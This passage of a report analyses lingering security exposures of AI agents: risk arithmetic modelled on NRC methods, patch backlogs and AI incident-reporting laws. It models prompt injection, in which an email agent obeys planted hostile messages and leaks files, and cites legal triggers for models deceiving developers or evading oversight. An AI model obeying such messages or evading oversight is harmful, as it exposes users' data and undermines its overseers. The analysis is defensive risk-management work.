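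No accident had started, but the NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) treats the three faults together as a significant precursor. The table gives the report's best estimates for a year of operation.

| Faults included | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Corroded head | 6 in 10,000 |
| Sump that debris could block | 1 in a million |
| Pumps that debris could damage | 3 in a million |
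| All three | 6 in 1,000 |

The separate figures add up to about 6 in 10,000, a tenth of the combined result. A blocked sump matters only after a leak, and large leaks are normally extremely rare. The corroded head raised the chance of a large leak during the year from 5 in a million to about 3 in 100. The NRC then estimated a 20 per cent chance that the sump would fail after such a leak and an 80 per cent chance that operators could not recover it:

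0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

This one sequence accounts for most of the combined risk. A reviewer who scored the sump alone would have had little reason to hurry. In its separate process for judging plant owners, the NRC rated the problems individually and gave the sump a lower rating than the head.

When faults overlap in time, the NRC also scores the overlap separately. If two pumps are each out of order for three months but only six weeks coincide, analysts score those six weeks as a combination and the remaining time as single faults. An agent's disabled approvals and production credentials could be treated the same way if the record gives separate dates for each.

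Even these calculations depend on uncertain inputs. The standard plant model had put the chance of a sump failure at 5 in 100,000. After newer research and the discovery of the debris, the NRC raised that to 1 in 5 for a large leak at Davis-Besse. Other assumptions about the sump moved the combined result from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 100. The NRC has detailed models of every plant and long records of how often equipment fails, but overseers of AI agents have nothing comparable.

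### Added expected events

The basic calculation still works for agents. An organisation would first choose the event it is worried about, such as a private file reaching a stranger, and then calculate:

added expected events = (event rate with the exposure − event rate without it) × number of sessions in the exposure window

Suppose an email agent runs 200 sessions a day and the exposure lasts 90 days, giving 18,000 sessions. Without the exposure, a file would leak in 1 session in a million, perhaps through some other route. With it, the rate is 10 in a million. The exposure therefore adds:

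(10 − 1) / 1,000,000 × 18,000 = 0.162 events

If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one added event is 1 − e^(−0.162), or about 15 per cent. Halving either the exposure window or the number of sessions would halve the expected number of added events.

If the rate with the exposure were really 100 in a million, the same 90 days would add about 1.8 events, with an 83 per cent chance of at least one. The organisation can get the dates and number of sessions from its records, but the result depends heavily on a rate it may not know to within a factor of ten.

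By the rule of three, a clean record for all 90 days would rule out only rates above about 167 in a million, so it would not settle the question.

The organisation could make a better estimate by breaking the rate into steps, as the NRC does with accidents. For the email agent, this might mean:

- 1 session in 1,000 includes a hostile message;
- the model obeys 1 hostile message in 10;
- 1 attempted theft in 10 gets past the other controls.

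Multiplying these gives 10 in a million, or one in 100,000. Mail logs could help estimate the first figure, and staff could test the other two by planting messages in a copy of the system. This is much quicker than waiting for such a rare event, though real attackers may write better messages than the testers do.

Each figure has to be an estimate for cases where the previous steps have already happened. A message that fools the agent may also fool a monitor that uses the same model, so the monitor's success rate on ordinary messages would overstate its chance of catching that message. The NRC faces a similar problem when identical generators can fail for the same reason. At Sequoyah, a stronger assumption about shared failures raised the NRC's estimate by 51 per cent for one reactor and 134 per cent for the other.

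The formula counts events but doesn't measure their harm. An organisation would need a separate calculation for each serious effect, because an extra misfiled document and an extra deleted database are not equally bad. When deciding whether to fix an exposure, it should count only the sessions it expects from now on, because a repair cannot undo past risk.

### A new model with the same settings

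A model update could change the email agent's risk even if its tools, credentials and approval settings stayed the same. If the new model followed every hostile message instead of 1 in 10, the event rate would rise from 10 to 100 in a million. If it followed only 1 in 100, the rate through this route would fall to 1 in a million. The differences between models in Anthropic's security tests suggest that such changes are a practical concern, though the tests do not measure the rate for a particular office.

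Suppose the less cautious model arrives after the first 30 days. The organisation has to calculate the two periods separately:

(9 × 6,000 + 99 × 12,000) / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.24 added events

If it overlooked the update, it would calculate 0.162, even though its record of the settings was accurate throughout.

An exposure record therefore needs the exact model version and the dates on which it was in use. A product name is not enough if the supplier can change the model behind it. Salomon and colleagues count the model as part of an agent's set-up, but they do not require its version in their minimum record. The configuration snapshots in the evidence field could include the version.

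### Ranking exposures without a precise score

Organisations that lack reliable numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. Louis Anthony Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that the grid can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a "low" likelihood means less than 10 per cent a year, a "medium" one means 10 to 50 per cent, and a "medium" loss means $100,000 to $1 million. A 9 per cent chance of losing $900,000 is then "low" likelihood and a 12 per cent chance of losing $150,000 is "medium", so the grid can rank the second risk higher, although its expected loss is $18,000 a year and the first's is $81,000.

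| Exposure | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Position in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900,000 | Low likelihood, medium loss | $81,000 |
| B | 12% | $150,000 | Medium likelihood, medium loss | $18,000 |

The matrix ranks B higher, although A's expected loss is four and a half times as large. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when common harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Harms from AI agents may well follow that pattern, with many misfiled documents for every deleted database.

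AIVSS has a similar difficulty because it sorts its scores into bands. Users are meant to act on the difference between 6.8 ("Medium") and 7.2 ("High") but ignore the much larger difference between 7.2 and 8.9, which are both "High". OWASP warns that a one-point gap represents different amounts of risk at different points on the scale, and that users should not average the scores. Yet its formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores and factor ratings as if they were ordinary measurements. A score also depends on the choice of formula, as the disagreement between AgentRiskBOM's two scorers showed.

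Salomon and colleagues do not claim to have a validated score. For now, they suggest prioritizing exposures by their impact, the systems within reach, the agent's autonomy, the number of people and machines affected, the visibility of the agent's actions, the duration of the exposure, how far the agent's authority exceeds its expected tasks, and what the agent has already done. A record can list these facts without combining them into a score. Two managers might still weigh them differently, but they could see what they disagreed about, which is hard with a single figure of 8.9.

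A decision tree makes that judgement more consistent. The reviewer answers a short series of questions, and the answers determine an action, such as fixing the problem immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. OWASP is working on a version for agents based on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, and intends organisations to use it alongside AIVSS. A tree can contain bad thresholds, as a matrix can, but it can also include a rule that applies whatever the average score is, such as always requiring a check before an agent deletes the only copy of something.

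A rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a leak would cost the organisation $500,000, and it expects to run another 18,000 sessions before it replaces the email agent. A $2,000 fix is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.004 leaks on average, which means lowering the rate by about 0.22 per million sessions. The organisation should make that fix whether the exposure adds 9 or 99 leaks per million sessions. But a $200,000 fix has to lower the rate by about 22 per million to pay for itself, so the organisation would have good reason to pay for testing the model before it decides.

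## Do recorded exposures get fixed?

Most security teams already know of more problems than they have time to repair. A register of standing exposures might therefore only add to their backlog, taking up staff time without making the agents any safer. There appear to be no published repair rates for agent exposures. The closest evidence comes from software flaws, which organisations have counted, ranked and repaired for decades.

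### Flaws arrive faster than repairs

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries between January and 13 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The site CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

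That percentage should be read with caution, because the number of published flaws has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to issue identifiers. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones. Still, attackers use only a small minority of recorded flaws. Most dangers in a register of exposures would probably never cause harm either, and staff would not know in advance which ones would.

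Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its models, has reported flaws much faster than they have been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger in early November listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares the ledger with its September version and shows that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.

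The ledger probably understates the repairs. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. By the end of November, a newer tally in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the confirmed patches at 629 out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, still only 12 per cent.

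Much of the delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated that staff had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. The other six were real but minor. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they received more AI-generated reports than their staff could check.

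An organisation that scans its agents automatically could create the same problem. If the scan produces 100 plausible exposures a month and staff can check and fix 80, the backlog grows by 240 a year, even if the records are well designed.

### How much of the backlog gets closed

The best figures concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. These should be the flaws that organisations are most likely to fix promptly. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon in 2025 fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

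*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's report. Each "instance" in the data is one catalogue flaw on one system. The table compares the first and last of the four years. The second and fourth rows can be calculated from the other two.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of catalogue flaws | 68.7 million | 527.3 million |
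| Closed within 28 days of listing | about 38 million | about 343 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 31 million | 184 million |
| Share still open | 45% | 35% |

In 2025, organisations closed about nine times as many instances within 28 days as in 2022, and a larger share of the total, but the number left open grew sixfold. The share left open was lower in 2024, at 27 per cent, than in 2025. About 9 per cent of the 2025 instances, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. Qualys sells tools for managing flaws, so it has an interest in arguing that only automated repair can keep up. Some of the growth may have come from Qualys scanning more machines.

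Other measures give quite different speeds. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others, while Abbasi gives a median of nine days from detection to closure. Moody's figures run from the day a flaw became public, whereas Verizon's run from the day an organisation detected it. An average that covers only closed cases also makes fixes look faster than they are, because the hardest cases are still open. Verizon therefore adopted a survival curve, which includes unfixed cases by plotting the share still open each week.

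### What deadlines changed

CISA started the catalogue in 2021 and issued a directive, *BOD 22-01*, that required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. According to the directive, attackers had used less than 4 per cent of known flaws, so agencies would do better to fix those before thousands of others that might never matter. They also needed to act quickly, because attackers were already using 42 per cent of the exploited flaws on the day they became public.

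Federal agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Even so, the number of catalogue flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at these agencies, according to an earlier SecurityWeek report. It fell by 31 per cent among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the same list. Both figures come from CISA's assessment of its own programme.

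Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), an outside analysis, supports this. It reports that organisations took a median of 175 days to resolve flaws listed in the catalogue and 621 days to resolve others, and that the directives improved federal agencies' performance. But organisations met CISA's deadline for only 40 per cent of the listed flaws on average. The difference in median times also overstates the catalogue's effect, since people would have hurried to fix many of the listed flaws anyway. Comparing organisations that have a duty to act with those that don't is more informative, although federal agencies also differ from local governments in staff and money.

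These results suggest that a short list with dates gets more attention than a long one without them, and that requiring progress reports probably also helps. They don't show that a list alone makes organisations safer. The patching figures also don't separate flaws that managers have formally accepted from those nobody has dealt with, so they don't show how many accepted risks stay open indefinitely.

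In June 2026, CISA replaced the single catalogue rule with a new directive, BOD 26-04. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an instruction to set timelines by risk instead of treating all flaws equally. The urgency depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or complete control. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. Most deadlines under the old rule were 14 to 21 days. The new directive therefore shortens the most urgent deadlines and lets agencies leave low-risk flaws for later.

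### Why narrowing a permission can be easier than patching

A company with a flaw in its software often has to wait for the supplier to fix it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects agents to other systems through the Model Context Protocol. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of the others still had no fix. A company that uses one of these connectors can't repair the connector's code, but it can often disconnect it or give it a read-only credential.

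Whether a flaw gets fixed may depend on who controls the system. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, while outside maintainers had confirmed 629 patches for the flaws it reported to them. Anthropic could assign its own staff to the internal issues. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic did not say how many internal issues remained, and the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty.

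Removing an ability also deals with problems that nobody has found yet. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". The term means removing features and access that an attacker could use. For the developers whose agents could alter a live database, read-only credentials would block deletions by any command or script that used them.

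Such a change can also save work. Suppose an exposure sets off 12 alerts a month and each takes half an hour to investigate, or six hours in total. If recording and fixing the exposure takes 20 hours, the organisation recovers that time in a little over three months. Fixing an exposure that produces no alerts, such as the email assistant's from March to May, saves no investigation time, so the organisation has to justify the work by the harm it might prevent.

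### Why people keep the permissions

A software patch usually leaves useful functions alone, but narrowing a permission may take away something people rely on. The three developers had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. If a security team only switched approvals back on, the developers would have the same reason to switch them off again. One person can also undo a narrower setting in seconds, whereas a patched program normally stays patched.

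Leaving the approvals on doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. The developer will see a dangerous request about once every 40 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. If the agent asks only before it changes a live system, perhaps twice a day, the developer will see 80 requests in those 40 days. If the dangerous action is one of those changes, the developer is much more likely to notice it.

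Research on web browsers suggests that people don't ignore every warning, and that their response depends a good deal on which warning they see. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. However, a browser warning interrupts someone who wants to visit one page, while an agent may interrupt the same developer all day, so developers could approve agents' requests more automatically.

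An exposure is therefore more likely to stay closed if the fix doesn't disrupt ordinary work. Salomon and colleagues propose giving the developers read-only access by default and temporary extra access on request. This avoids disruption if requests take seconds, but if each one takes a day, somebody will probably find a permanent credential and keep it.

### Four choices that affect closure

An **entry threshold** determines whether staff can keep up. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate in a small, high-impact subset of software flaws, and recommends ranking flaws by how likely they are to be exploited, how exposed the affected system is and how much damage could follow. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also argues that severity scores alone are not enough.

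An organisation could adapt CISA's four questions for agents. It might open a record only if an agent can cause serious harm in a live system without an independent check. It could then require a fix within three days if text from outsiders can trigger the harm and nobody could reverse it, and allow longer otherwise. Weaker findings, such as a broad permission in an isolated test environment, would stay in the ordinary configuration reports.

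The threshold should not require evidence that harm has already occurred. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on VulnCheck's decoy copies of a medical records system. Attackers began using five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and eight flaws in total over the next few weeks. None was in CISA's catalogue by early December. An organisation that waited for a listing would have acted too late, and one that waits for an incident before recording an exposure would make the same mistake.

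A **named owner** needs the power to make the change or get it made. Poireault notes that Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. But asking for a report does not commit anyone to fixing the flaw. In the developers' case, one person should be responsible for the result even if three administrators carry out the steps. If a record goes unanswered, it should go to somebody more senior on a set date. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) takes a similar step for software flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

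An **expiry date** on an accepted risk does little if it only triggers a reminder. If an organisation accepts five exposures a month and none expires, it has 180 after three years. If each acceptance instead lasts a year and managers renew half of those that expire, the total is 105 after three years and levels off at 120. The lower total reflects less risk only if the exposures that aren't renewed are fixed. The strongest arrangement is to withdraw the agent's access automatically on the expiry date unless a manager renews the acceptance and gives a reason. Suddenly withdrawing access could itself cause harm if the agent runs an essential service, so the owner would need notice and a tested alternative.

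Deadlines for fixes are sometimes extended. In November, some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were already past its 90-day limit and still not public, and Anthropic gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Such extensions can be reasonable, but the organisation should record each one and keep the original date. Otherwise, a record that has been open for a year can look on time.

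A **re-test** after each change guards against fixes that fail or don't last. In the developers' case, a program could repeat the dummy-table test every night and reopen the record if any attempt succeeds. This would catch a developer restoring the old access, or an update doing so by accident. Staff would still have to repeat the wider search for other credentials from time to time.

### A trial of exposure records

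Salomon and colleagues predict that their process will lead to more verified closures and shorter exposures than handling alerts alone. A company with many development teams could test this by randomly assigning some teams to handle alerts as usual and others to also keep exposure records with owners, deadlines and closing tests. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because team members often share credentials and a fix for one person may protect the rest.

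The two groups should have the same staff hours for security work, so that the trial doesn't measure the effect of extra labour along with the effect of the records. Both should also receive the same findings from the same scans, as alerts in the first group and as records in the second. Otherwise the first group might not search for exposures at all, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of the records from the effect of searching.

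This design raises an ethical problem because the researchers would know about dangers that the first group might not fix. They could set a severity threshold, warn any team immediately about dangers above it, and report those cases separately. They could also give every team the new process eventually and randomise only the order in which teams start.

Harmful events are too rare to be the trial's main measure. If they occur ten times per million sessions and the records halve that rate, the trial would need about 4.7 million sessions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring how many exposures remain open would allow a much smaller trial. If half normally remain open after 90 days and the records reduce this to 35 per cent, about 170 independent exposures in each group would be enough. Exposures within a team tend to resemble each other, so with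 ten per team and a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 323 exposures, or 33 teams, in each group.

The researchers should report:

- the share of exposures still open each week, including those never fixed, with accepted risks counted as open;
- the share that an independent tester confirms as closed, and the share that returns within 90 days;
- the number of accepted risks, and how many have passed their expiry date;
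- hours spent on alerts, records and repairs;
- the work the agents complete, the time people wait for approvals, and how often they switch approvals off;
- the share of harmless but clearly forbidden test requests that people approve.

The last two measures would show whether a team had closed its records by making the agents less useful or by adding prompts that nobody reads. The testers should not know which group a team belongs to. They should also examine a sample of configurations with no open record, since a team can keep its backlog short by recording very little.

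If the second group closed more exposures in the same number of hours, the backlog objection would be much weaker for organisations like the one in the trial. If both groups did equally well once they had the same findings, the useful part would be the search, and the company could send the findings to its existing ticketing system.

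## Who should receive the records: law, liability and disclosure

A record of an unfixed exposure names an agent, the access it has and the control it lacks. Staff need those details to fix the problem, but an attacker could use them to exploit it. If the agent harms somebody before the problem is fixed, the record could be used in court as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company that expects its records to reach attackers or courts may decide not to write them.

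### What four audiences could do with a record

The deployer (the organisation that runs the agent) needs the whole record. For the email assistant, that includes the account it uses, the files that account can open and every way a file could leave.

A supplier can make a change that protects all its customers. For instance, only the mail service's supplier can separate the bundled permissions that let the email assistant send mail as well as read it. The supplier needs to know about the bundling, but not whose salary records were accessible. Suppliers also have information that their customers need. Irregular, for example, was better placed than any one AI company to check all its test environments for an open internet connection.

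A regulator can compare organisations. If 30 banks use the same assistant, each bank sees one exposure, but the regulator can see that all 30 exposures have the same cause. It could then press the supplier for a fix, or ask why one bank has left its record open for a year. It needs each record's product, severity, dates and status to do this, and it can examine the rest during an inspection.

The public includes customers, researchers and other companies with similar agents. Those companies can search their own systems if they know the pattern and the remedy, and they rarely need to know who else has the problem. Customers have a stronger claim to know which company is affected if it would help them protect themselves. For example, they could stop emailing tax returns to an office that has chosen to leave the exposure open.

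### What the law requires after an event

Existing laws mostly require reports to regulators after something has happened. The table compares three EU laws and two American state laws. The EU laws are the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models.

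| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
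| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Reporting rules in force since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
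| DORA | Financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | In force since January 2025 |

The AI Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An ordinary email assistant or coding agent would not normally qualify. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 73 would not require a report about a dangerous configuration that had not yet hurt anyone.

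SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This kind requires no injury, but the model must still act. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than the loss of PocketOS's database caused.

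The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering standing exposures because it requires reports about flaws as well as incidents. But companies must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands, so on those facts a similar flaw today would not require a report. Companies may report other vulnerabilities and near misses voluntarily. The Act also applies to the makers of products, so it would not cover the owner of the email assistant, who did not make one.

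### Duties that apply before anything happens

Other parts of the same laws do cover lasting dangers. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life and collect data on its performance after sale. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. This duty does not require harm to have occurred, but like the rest of the high-risk rules, it will not apply until the postponed dates.

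SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer could report a badly isolated test environment if it thought a catastrophe might follow, but it would not list the credentials of an ordinary coding agent.

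Of the laws already in force, DORA comes closest to requiring an exposure record. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and identify which ones support critical functions. If a supplier disclosed a weakness in its email assistant, a regulator could use the registers to find the banks that had bought it, but not to see which of them had let the assistant send mail. DORA also requires firms to identify their technology risks, map the configuration of critical assets and the links between them, and confirm that they have fully dealt with weaknesses found in testing. A supervisor could reasonably apply these requirements to an agent's tools and credentials. For European banks, therefore, the argument that existing controls already require most of an exposure record is fairly strong. The other laws in the table support it much less.

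### Proposals in the US Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, is the American proposal closest to a shared register of exposures. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved it 35–0 that month. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists it in a package with nine other AI bills.

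The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered in committee, defines an AI flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be implicit, and a flaw can exist without malicious intent or harm. The wording resembles the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but covers more than security. Under this definition, the email assistant would have had a flaw from March if its owner had a rule, even an unwritten one, against giving strangers private files.

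NIST would run a voluntary reporting programme and either create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, it would only bring people together to consider a tracking process and assess whether it would be worth the cost. The bill therefore gives lasting conditions priority over events, while most current law does the opposite. But NIST would still have to decide which flaws belong in the database, and a combination of settings used privately by one company might not qualify. The bill also doesn't require a flaw to have an owner or a test for when it can be closed, and it gives companies that report flaws no protection from lawsuits.

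A national database also needs a stable institution to run it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reports a plan to write CISA's responsibility for the CVE system into law after a contracting failure in 2025.

Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require reports of more than incidents. Developers of models that the Commerce Department considers a significant risk would have seven days to report certain events, such as a model evading human oversight. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, even if nobody had used them. Another provision covers near misses in which a third party's conduct "or other fortuity", and not the developer's safeguards, averted the harm. The mistyped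 address that saved the tax return in May is an example of such luck, though the bill covers only serious risks to national security or public safety. It also applies only to developers, so the company that gave an agent its credentials would not have to report anything.

The Defense Department proposal, part of the House's annual defence bill, more closely resembles an exposure record. The May subcommittee text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines incidents and vulnerabilities separately. Incidents include events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, and vulnerabilities include a "systemic issue" in an AI system or related component that could lead to unauthorised or unintended behaviour. If the three developers had worked for the department, their agents' unchecked access to live databases would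 probably have counted as a vulnerability, and the deletion of the temporary tables might have counted as an incident.

One official would receive all the reports and decide whether each needed a response across the department, within one programme or locally. Problems classed as department-wide would require a written plan, and somebody would have to confirm that the measures were in place before staff went on using the system. That is a strong test of whether a problem has been fixed, but the text does not require one for local problems, and a dangerous configuration on three laptops might well be classed as local.

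None of these proposals appears to have become law. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the House passed the defence bill, including the reporting programme, on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the version from the Senate's armed services committee. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with one sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

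*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from the autumn under which NIST would write standards for deploying agents, including a continuous, machine-readable inventory. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would face pressure to meet them. Sabin adds that AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session.

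A Senate bill would require companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report both at regular intervals and when problems arise. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that contractors would describe their security measures to the Pentagon and certify at least every 90 days that the description was still accurate. They would report national security incidents within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. The regular certification matters most for standing exposures, because contractors would have to recheck their security measures even if nothing had gone wrong.

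### The fear of lawsuits

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to share their own incident data with it and with each other. After eight years, they mostly have not. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames tort law, under which people sue for harm. A victim has to establish a harm, so the victim's lawyers would look for an honest account of how an AI system caused one. They can often obtain it through discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. This gives companies a reason not to describe their failures, especially the companies that understand them best.

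McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, and to about 2,000 similar lawsuits still pending. Liability may also widen. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

The incentive is real, but McGregor does not measure how often it stops a company from keeping records. He notes that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. Anthropic and OpenAI also published detailed accounts of break-ins by their models this year. But the companies had to tell the outside victims anyway, so these accounts are weak evidence of how a company treats a problem that only its own staff know about.

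McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. They already have institutions for sharing information about software flaws, and companies object less to such sharing than to official collections of evidence about harmful products. But many agent failures involve no attacker, so a programme limited to attacks would leave out cases like PocketOS's deleted database. Recording exposures could partly avoid this problem. An agent with excessive credentials has a security weakness, whether an attacker exploits it or the agent makes a mistake. A record written before any harm occurs also describes no injury that anyone could sue over.

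### Exposure records as evidence

That advantage disappears once the exposure causes harm. An incident report describes what went wrong, but an exposure record written beforehand can show what the company knew might go wrong, when it found out, who was responsible and what the remedy was. If the exposure had been on record for a long time and was never fixed, the first victim would usually find that record more useful against the company than the incident report.

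American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Take the email agent whose exposure added 0.162 expected leaks over 90 days, and suppose that each leak does $500,000 of harm to the people whose files escape:

0.162 × $500,000 = $81,000

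If a $2,000 fix would have prevented nearly all of that, the company would struggle to defend its decision to wait. The company's own record would give the victims' lawyers figures they would otherwise have to reconstruct.

Evidence that a defendant knew of a danger can also increase the damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and inexpensive changes were available.

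Keeping no records is risky too, because courts also ask what a careful company should have known. A company that never checked its agents for the lethal trifecta, a danger publicised since 2025, could not show that it had taken care. The table shows how each side might argue from each of four situations.

| Situation when the harm occurs | The victim's argument | The company's argument |
|---|---|---|
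| No record | A careful company would have found the exposure | Nobody knew about it |
| Open record, past its deadline | The company knew and did nothing | Weak, unless there was a good reason for the delay |
| Accepted risk, with reasons | The reasons were poor or a cheap fix was available | A responsible person weighed the risk |
| Closed record, but the fix failed | The closing test was inadequate | The company took reasonable care |

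Legally, a short list that staff work through promptly is probably safer than no list, and a long list that nobody acts on is the least safe. A high entry threshold and firm deadlines therefore protect a company in court and keep its backlog manageable.

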